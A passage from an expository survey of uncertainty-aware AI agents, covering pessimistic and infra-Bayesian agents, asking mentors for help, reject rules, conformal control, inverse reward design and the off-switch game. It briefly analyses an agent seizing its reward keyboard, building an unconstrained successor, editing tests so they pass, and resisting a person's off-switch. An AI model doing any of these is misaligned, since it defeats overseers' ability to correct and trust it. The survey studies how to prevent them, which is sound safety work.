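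This reply is reasonable for β = 0.99, but the safety guarantee may need a β of around 0.99999999. At that level the agent could rely only on patterns that were almost beyond doubt, and it is much less clear that people miss many such patterns.

A moderate β might still prevent some important failures. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's rewards, and the agent has two models of what determines them. In one, the reward depends on the people's satisfaction, and in the other, it depends only on which keys are pressed, so seizing the keyboard would be worth 1. If the agent gives the keyboard model a weight of 0.7, seizing the keyboard has an expected value of 0.7, which beats an honest plan worth 0.6. With β at 0.8, the agent must consider both models. Seizing the keyboard would leave the people dissatisfied, so its worst-case value is 0 and the agent prefers the honest plan. Cohen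 and Hutter give a version of this argument but warn that, in the spirit of pessimism, reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

### Golden Handcuffs

A newer design produces similar caution without a worst-case rule. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) start from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximizes expected reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent has been getting good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal.

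Let q be the probability that a plan leads to −L for ever. Otherwise the plan is worth at most 1, so its value is no higher than

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − (L + 1)q.

The agent hands over to a mentor whenever its best plan is worth −1 or less. By this formula, this happens once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.002 if L is 999.

In the live-service example, suppose destroying the customers' data is worth −L instead of 0. The plan's expected value becomes 0.838 − 0.03L. With L = 10 this is 0.54, and with L = 100 it is −2.16, so at L = 100 the agent hands over unless it has a better plan. L therefore controls how cautious the agent is, as β did before, but the probability of the disaster now matters as well. If the bad model had a weight of 0.0003, L = 100 would lower the plan's value by only 0.03.

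The agent still needs to learn what its mentors know, so it also lets one of them take over at random. These periods become rarer but longer over time.

### Where the imagined losses come from

AIXI's prior includes every computable world, so for every event that a program can recognize, it includes a doom model, which is a world that behaves normally until the event happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. A world's prior weight roughly halves with each extra bit in its program. A short program can specify "the first time anyone deletes the last backup", but singling out one routine patch among thousands takes a long program, so the agent puts very little weight on a disaster at that exact moment.

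Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a fixed constant, then the agent will never cause the event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. Unlike the 2020 result, this leaves no small probability of failure.

The agent may need more than one precedent before it can cause the event itself. It can be responsible for the nth occurrence only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L/2^(K + C). If L is a thousand times the minimum of 2^(K + C), mentors must be responsible for all of the first 36 occurrences.

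Unlike the old design, the new one can learn from several mentors and do about as well as the best of them. It no longer needs mentor-models to decide when to hand over, and a more complicated true world no longer weakens its safety guarantee. It also limits how often the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor. Over the first T steps, the number of such steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above 0. Ignoring constants and ε, the limit is about 10,000 steps in the first million and a million in the first billion.

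Such a rate is hard to get for an agent that considers every computable world, because its confidence that no future reward will be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this problem by relying mainly on the agent's confidence about the near future, which usually grows much sooner.

### What the guarantee costs

The paper's limit on the agent's total squared shortfall over T steps has very large constants. One term is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The squared shortfall can't exceed 1 per step, so the limit is uninformative until this term drops below T. With L = 999, that takes about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L required, which multiplies the number of steps by about 64. The agent might learn far faster than the limit guarantees, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

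The mentors also have to be in control much of the time. Under the schedule in the proof, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, mentors control about 70% of the steps around the millionth and 26% around the billionth. Safety handovers could add up to 1.4 million steps over the agent's lifetime if L is 999 and the true world has a prior weight of one in a million. No human could supply this much supervision, but a developer could choose a lighter schedule, and the mentors could be trusted programs.

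Shah's objection therefore still applies. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If none of the mentors can achieve something that has a short description, the agent can't achieve it either. They suggest using bolder mentors that engineers have formally verified to be safe. They also note that nobody can compute the agent exactly, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

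### Deciding with a set of probabilities

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent both begin with a weight for every world, but sometimes there is no good basis for those weights. An agent might know that a method's success rate lies between 0.3 and 0.7 but have no reason to favour any figure in that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

An agent in this position can work with the whole set of probability distributions that fit what it knows. The set is called a credal set if it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the term to Levi and the general theory to Walley. The agent calculates an option's expected value under each distribution and uses the lowest value, called the lower expectation. A mixture's expected value lies between those of its parts, so the agent only has to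 check the corners of the set. For the method above, it checks 0.3 and 0.7 and uses 0.3.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making built on sets like these. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, presents it as a response to the problem that the true world may not be one the agent considered possible. An agent that can't describe the world exactly may still know some facts about it. For example, the success rate may stay between 0.3 and 0.7 in a world far too complicated to model. This guarantees an average reward of at least 0.3, but only if the rate can't leave that range. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at the same mathematics by extending AIXI to more general goals.

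Worst-case rules cause a problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test is equally likely to pass or fail, and the agent can't assign probabilities to two possible worlds, A and B.

| Outcome | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Test fails | 1 | 0 |
| Test passes, agent takes the bold option | 0 | 1 |
| Test passes, agent takes the safe option | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the test, planning to take the bold option is worth 0.5 in both worlds, while planning to take the safe option is worth 0.7 in A but only 0.2 in B. The bold plan has the better worst case, so the agent chooses it. Suppose the test then passes. If the agent now ignores the possibility that the test could have failed, the bold option has a worst case of 0 and the safe option has a worst case of 0.4. The agent therefore abandons its plan, even though it had foreseen that the test might pass.

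Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the reversal by recording the reward the agent would have received in each world if the test had failed. World A gets a fixed credit of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and World B gets nothing. The bold option then still scores 0.5 and the safe one 0.2. Without this credit the agent can't rely on its own plans, though it may seem odd to count something that didn't happen.

### First experiments

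In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they call the first working prototype of an infra-Bayesian agent, which handles simple repeated choices. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In one test, the agent chose between two options whose success rates could change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always took the second, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. Its regret can't exceed 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first.

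The Bayesian agents in this test did worse in the worst case, but each was certain of one corner of the possible range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second option. They also note that their agent wouldn't switch even if the first option kept yielding more reward. Refusing to switch makes sense if an opponent sets the rates and might be laying a trap, but otherwise it loses reward.

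An agent can learn under Knightian uncertainty if something about the world stays fixed. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies repeated choices among options, each with a fixed but unknown credal set. At every step an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen option's set, and the agent learns what reward it can guarantee itself. For some families of problems, she proves an upper bound on the agent's regret relative to the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets.

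Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor reacts to the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box and a the predictor's accuracy. The average payoff is

10 × (p(2a − 1) + 1 − a) + (1 − p).

The expected payoff rises with p when 10(2a − 1) is greater than 1, which happens when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 0.55. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the opaque box above that point and both boxes below it. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test is weak evidence of how it acts under uncertainty. The test does show that the agent can evaluate whole policies, which matters when others anticipate its behaviour, as human drivers do with an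 autonomous car.

In the most informative test, one option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 option also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The published results imply that this chance was about 1% per try and that each run had about 100 tries. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option was which, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky.

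| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times as high as the Bayesian's, because it kept choosing the option that gave less reward.

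Over 100 tries, always taking the lower-reward option earns 40 less than the alternative in a safe world, while always taking the higher-reward option earns an average of 960 less in a risky world. These expected losses balance when 4% of worlds are risky, so caution is the better choice above that share. A Bayesian agent can therefore do well without an accurate prior, as long as it correctly judges whether the probability of a risky world is above or below 4%. Assuming the worst makes sense for an agent that can't make that judgment, or for one whose users would consider the disaster far worse than −1,000.

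## Asking for help or declining to act

Besides changing how it weighs its options, an uncertain agent can pass a case to a person or a stronger model, or decline to act. Agents that plan for the worst case do this by deferring to a mentor, but an agent can decide when to ask without a list of possible worlds, since the oldest rule for asking uses only a probability and a penalty.

### Chow's rule

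Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can reject a character instead of guessing, so Chow assigned penalties to rejections as well as to errors. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives the best rule for when to reject.

Suppose a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Compared with rejecting, a right answer gains c and a wrong one loses 1 − c. The earlier threshold for an attempt, L/(G + L), then becomes 1 − c, so the machine should answer when its best guess is right with a probability of

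p > 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The machine doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose a machine raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.82 and rejects another 2% of cases. Those cases had an error probability of about 0.19, so the overall error rate falls by 0.02 × 0.19, or about 0.4 percentage points. If the machine's probabilities are right, nobody has to check any answers to calculate this.

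*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule is no longer the best one when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. Suppose the coding agent states 0.85 for every bug, but actually fixes 90% of display bugs and 60% of database bugs. At c = 0.2, it should keep the display bugs and hand over the database bugs. A single threshold can't separate them, but thresholds of 0.8 for display bugs and 0.9 for database bugs can.

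### Comparing the agent with the helper

Chow's rule gives rejection a fixed cost, as if the helper did equally well on every case. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that also includes new experiments, describe an alternative called learning to defer. It compares the agent's expected loss with the helper's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If a fix is worth 1 and a failure 0, the agent succeeds with probability p, the helper succeeds with probability h, and asking costs k, then the agent should ask when

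h − k > p.

The next table applies this to three bugs, with k = 0.1. The last column assumes a failed patch does damage worth −2 and leaving the bug alone is worth 0.

| Bug | Agent's chance | Engineer's chance | Value of asking | Best choice | Best choice if failure is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Agent | Engineer |
| Hard, in the team's own code | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Engineer | Engineer |
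| Hard, in a language the engineer doesn't know | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Agent | Leave it alone |

The agent is equally unsure of both hard bugs, but asking the engineer helps with only one. The engineer is less likely than the agent to fix the bug in the unfamiliar language, so asking would waste the engineer's time and lower the chance of a fix. When failure does damage, neither should attempt that bug, and the engineer should take the routine bug even though the agent is 90% sure of fixing it.

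*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compared predicting an agent's failure with predicting the benefit of intervening, using ALFWorld, a set of household tasks simulated in text. The researchers replayed agents' runs up to a chosen point and tried different actions from there to see whether help would have changed the result. They then trained the same kind of predictor on each target. Predicting the benefit of intervening gave a regret of 0.09, compared with 0.51 for predicting failure. In a live test on 300 new tasks, where help meant handing over to a stronger model, a controller based on predicted benefit handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller based on the risk of failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where help made less difference.

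Recalibrating the risk score wouldn't have closed this gap. The usual methods change the scores but keep their order, so a threshold still can't separate two cases that have the same risk but need different treatment.

Help can also interrupt work that was going well. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a second language model criticized agents in the middle of their tasks. This consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, and in some cases their performance collapsed. Suppose criticism rescues 5% of the runs that would have failed and spoils 3% of those that would have succeeded. For an agent with an 80% success rate, it rescues 1% of all runs and spoils 2.4%. At a 30% success rate, it rescues 3.5% and spoils 0.9%. The study's gains were similarly small, at 1 to 3 percentage points even with an ideal critic. A helper who takes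 over the task, like the stronger model in the ALFWorld test, may do more good than one who only comments on it. The paper recommends measuring both effects in a small pilot before using a critic.

### Handing over every decision

An agent could skip these comparisons if it had a helper it trusted with every decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which people can rationally delegate this much to an AI system, and the same mathematics applies to an agent delegating to a person. Even when the two share the same goals, delegating every possible decision is rational only if the agent has "total trust" in the helper, meaning that whenever it learns that the helper expects some quantity to be at least t, it comes to expect at least t too. If their goals might differ, the condition is stricter.

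Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from the paper, an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5. A forecaster says 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and 0.4 whenever it isn't, so the forecasts always favor the correct outcome but are far too close to 0.5. A bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains. At any price, letting the forecaster decide whether to bet is at least as good on average as the agent deciding alone. At a price of 0.5, the agent would gain nothing on average, while the forecaster would gain 0.25.

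At a price of 0.9, however, the forecaster refuses every bet, even those certain to win. An agent that knows how cautious the forecaster is should ask for the forecast and then place the bet itself. Asking for an opinion can therefore be better than handing over the decision, if the agent knows how to interpret the opinion.

### When one failure ends everything

The comparisons above average gains and losses, which is reasonable when later successes can make up for a failure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable failures, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet.

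Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run without a disaster. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step also averages 0.999, but over 1,000 steps the product is only 0.37. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach 0 as the planned number of steps T grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

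No method can reliably avoid catastrophe on every problem if the share of steps on which the agent asks a mentor for help shrinks to 0. Plaut and colleagues prove that on some problems regret then approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

A numerical example illustrates their proof. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that faces a million inputs and asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it picks the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe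 is about exp(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000, even though no single mistake is very dangerous.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is learnable, which requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and isn't too flexible. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an adversary chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs the class can label in every possible way, is a weaker requirement. It is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places. The example with 10,000 sections violates both conditions when the number of sections grows with the length of the run.

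Plaut and colleagues also assume what they call local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor would do for input x′ when it faces input x, the payoff changes by at most

L × the distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. An action that was safe in one case is therefore probably safe in a very similar one.

The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn at random by weight. It occasionally asks for help at random so that it can compare the policies with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

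The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much harm each mistake can do. For a longer run, the agent starts with a stricter distance rule. It makes more mistakes, but the harm from each one falls faster than their number grows, so the total risk shrinks.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version in which the agent asks fewer questions. The table shows how its bounds change with run length when each input is described by one number, ignoring constants and logarithms.

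| Steps | Questions | Share of steps | Mistakes | Cost per mistake | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32,000 | 3.2% | 32 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls much more slowly when inputs are complicated. If each input is described by n numbers, the bound after T steps is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. A coding agent would need far more than ten numbers to describe a bug, so the theorem doesn't show that it could become independent in any realistic time.

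The assumption about similarity is also demanding. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps just above 3 mm, a good description of the images has to place them far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct such a description, but it needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar cases. This could be hard for a coding agent, because the commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a single character. An agent that knows the first command and measures distance by the text would treat the second as familiar too.

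Both results compare the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too and still have low regret. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent.

### When an action changes what comes next

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. Most agents also have to get something done, and their actions affect the situations they meet later. The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem it calls "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which without trying one.

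Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets it. Another approach judges the agent only on how well it acts from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad gets a perfect score. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and follows its own path, so an early mistake counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

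They prove that, under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the agent's total regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Its average reward therefore approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches 0. The result requires no resets and allows an unlimited number of possible states. An agent that fell into Hell halfway through a run would lose a fixed share of the total reward, so the probability of such a fall must also approach 0.

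The proof reuses the agent that avoids catastrophe. Because that agent never sees its payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that fits the similarity assumption. The proof can therefore use payoffs that reflect the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It then separately bounds the reward lost by reaching worse states than the mentor and the reward lost by choosing worse actions within a state.

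The agent learns to match its mentor but is not guaranteed to do better. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can reach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumed a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world, whereas the new result allows situations that never repeat exactly.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

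An agent without a mentor may still be able to see how its decisions turn out. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use this feedback to control a single setting, λ, which makes the agent bolder as it rises. After each decision the agent observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

new λ = λ + η × (ε − loss).

Here ε is the average loss that the user will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. Suppose the coding agent attempts a bug only if its estimated chance of failure is below λ, and otherwise hands the bug to the engineer, which counts as zero loss. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a failure lowers λ by 0.045 and a success or handover raises it by 0.005, so nine successes or handovers cancel out one failure. If the agent's estimates are too optimistic, failures lower λ until the agent hands over enough bugs to bring its average loss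 down to about ε.

Adding up all the updates over t decisions gives

average loss = ε + (first λ − last λ)/(ηt).

The average can exceed ε only if λ has fallen, so the guarantee depends on λ having a floor. Lekeufack and colleagues get one by assuming that some setting is safe, meaning that if λ stays at or below it for K decisions, the average loss over those decisions is no more than ε. The result is

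average loss ≤ ε + ((first λ − safe λ)/η + K)/t.

For the coding agent, a λ of 0 is safe because the agent then hands over everything. If λ starts at 0.5, the limit after t bugs is 0.1 + 11/t, which is 0.21 after 100 bugs and 0.111 after 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of bugs, even if an adversary chooses them, and however poor the agent's estimates are.

The method adjusts decisions directly, so it can ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect them. The researchers tested it in simulation on a robot crossing a busy area, where the pedestrians followed recorded movements. The controller adjusted λ, the weight given to keeping away from people, to keep the robot at least two metres from them on average. The robot crossed faster than with an existing method that first builds a range of predictions for each pedestrian. But when η, which sets how quickly λ changes, was too small, λ adapted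 too slowly and the robot collided with people.

A low average loss does not rule out a single serious failure, just as a robot can keep an average distance of two metres from people and still hit someone. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 decisions, and one of them deletes the only copy of a customer's data. If the largest possible loss per decision is 1, the deletion raises the average loss by at most 0.001, and the agent becomes more cautious only after the data is gone.

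Changing the scale of the losses doesn't solve this. If deleting the data counts as 1 and an ordinary failure as 0.001, the bound for the coding agent still allows 11 deletions on top of the accepted average. For the bound to rule out a single loss of 1, λ would have to start so low that it stayed in the safe range for the whole run, and the agent would hand over every bug. The method suits frequent, small losses because the agent has to incur some of them to find the right setting.

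### Confidence gates in language-model agents

Agents built on language models often use a confidence threshold to decide when to act. Lin and colleagues review many of these. One, UALA, answers a question directly if its confidence is above a threshold set on a small sample of checked cases, and otherwise uses tools to look for information. This avoids unnecessary searches and keeps unreliable search results from affecting answers the model could give without them.

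An unnecessary tool call can lower an agent's accuracy as well as waste time. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a code interpreter for mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on one set fell from 63% to 49% when it hadn't been trained to use the interpreter, but rose to 77% when it had. A gate that decides when to call a tool therefore has to estimate whether the particular agent will do better with it, and should make the same comparison before asking a human for help.

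Lin and colleagues report that an agent's confidence in calling a tool and its confidence in the final answer can err in different directions, so no single correction fixes both. For example, an agent might estimate a 40% chance that a search is worthwhile when searches help 60% of the time, but be 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Lowering both figures would make its confidence in the answers more accurate but make it search even less. They recommend calibrating the two separately and giving each its own threshold, especially because the two mistakes have different consequences.

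They credit this finding to Xuan and colleagues, whose experiments actually compared confidence in final answers after using different kinds of tools. On factual questions that the model got wrong both with and without tools, its average confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with web search. On mathematics questions that it got wrong both ways, average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.89 after training with the code interpreter. They suggest that the model treats noisy search results as support for its answers, while running code gives it definite feedback. The claim about opposite errors in calling and answering is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it. The results do show a problem for any gate based on confidence in the final answer, since even 0.89 is high for answers that are all wrong.

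Robots can use a rule with a statistical guarantee to decide when to ask for help. KnowNo, which Lin and colleagues also describe, scores the possible next actions and keeps those above a threshold calibrated on past cases. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help. The threshold can be set to keep the right action in, say, 95% of cases, as long as new cases resemble the past ones. For a task with 20 such decisions, however, the general guarantee only limits the chance of dropping the right action at least once to 20 × 5%, or 100%.

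A rule for when to ask questions needs to distinguish missing facts from unclear instructions. If the coding agent doesn't know how a library works, it should look it up, because the owner may not know either. But only the owner can say whether to keep an old file format. One method in the survey picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption. But the best question may not be about what the agent is most unsure of. The agent might have no idea which of eight naming styles the owner likes, but the file format matters more if getting it wrong would make the patch useless.

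When an agent should ask for help depends on what it is about to do. Waiting can provide evidence about whether it needs help, but an irreversible step can remove the options that help would have offered. An agent with a 20% risk of failure can gain a lot from asking just before it deletes a backup, but may gain nothing from asking just afterwards. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an uncertainty estimate should be judged partly by how early it signals a possible failure.

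The survey cites a benchmark on which robots went ahead despite clear uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do, and suggests that a robot may have a useful warning signal that its decision rule doesn't use. An alternative is to restrict an agent's permissions before it starts, so that it can't perform certain irreversible operations however confident it is. For example, a coding agent without permission to delete backups can't delete one even if it overrates its own judgement. This measure is crude and will sometimes block a safe action.

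## Uncertainty about what the agent should value

The designer of a reward function can penalize only the outcomes they thought of, just as restricting an agent's permissions prevents only the harms someone anticipated. A reward can therefore be wrong even if it is written by hand and has none of the errors of a learned reward model. An agent can allow for this by assigning probabilities to several rewards that its designer may have meant.

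### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot comes to lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives into it.

They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the one she intended. She presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Let w be a reward she might have meant, and let V(w) be the value, judged by w, of what the robot does on her training map when it follows the written reward. The probability that she meant w is then proportional to

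prior(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w).

β measures how good she is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the robot learns nothing from her choice. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × value) over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the formula from favouring a candidate just because it scores every kind of behaviour highly.

No route on the training map crosses lava, so changing a candidate's reward for lava changes neither V(w) nor Z(w). The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay at the prior. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on a 2017 conference, explains that rewards for avoiding lava, ignoring it and seeking it out remain equally likely.

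The coding agent could face the same problem. Suppose its owner wrote the instruction "make all the tests pass" for projects where the agent couldn't edit the tests. On a project where it can, the instruction isn't evidence that editing them is acceptable.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't avoid the lava

Suppose reaching the target is worth 1, each square of dirt is worth −0.1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. A short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six squares of dirt.

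| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −9.3 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 0.7 | −9.3 |
| Detour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that averaging over reward functions gives the same plan as using the average reward function. Here the average reward for lava is 0, which is also what the engineer's reward function implied by leaving lava out, so the robot's uncertainty about lava does not affect its route.

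The planner therefore has to be risk-averse as well. The researchers' robot samples likely reward functions and picks the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. It can find the worst reward function for the whole route or for each square separately. Suppose half the sampled functions give lava −10 and ice +10, and the other half do the reverse. One lava square and one ice square add up to 0 under every function, but the square-by-square method counts −10 for each. This harsher method worked much better in their tests, probably because it didn't need any single sampled function to be pessimistic about every terrain at once. A follow-up paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes both methods and another that compares each state's reward with that of a baseline.

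In simulated grid worlds, the risk-averse robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors that had agreed during training disagreed about some lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The risk-averse robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labelled some lava as target. The risk-averse robot had to infer the intended reward from routes planned on those labels, which made it harder to work out what it was uncertain about.

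The robot also avoids good things that its designer never mentioned. If lava were really worth +10, the detour would give up 10.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also fails if no candidate reward is close to the true one. For example, a robot that scores terrain by simple sums of red, green and blue values may be unable to represent "avoid lava".

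### The off-switch game

If the agent can ask someone, uncertainty about the reward changes its behaviour even without risk aversion. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that an agent can treat an uncertain reward as its average only when it can't learn any more about that reward. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

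- Acting at once is worth the average of U.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

Waiting is at least as good on average as acting at once or switching off, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its gain over the better alternative is the smaller of two probability-weighted averages: the benefit that switching off would give up and the harm that acting at once would cause.

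The argument depends on the person's choice being informed by U. If the switch let the action through at random with probability p, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, which it thinks is worth between −40 and 60 to its user, with all values in that range equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that the user approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

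If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant still gains by asking, but only 0.5 instead of 8.

### People who make mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that the case for deferring to a person depends on how well that person decides. If a robot is certain how much its action is worth to the person, it learns nothing by deferring, and any chance that the person makes a mistake makes deferring the worse choice.

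When the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. S is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, so it measures how closely the person's decisions follow the real value. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, while the second is what the robot would lose if the person's interruptions were random.

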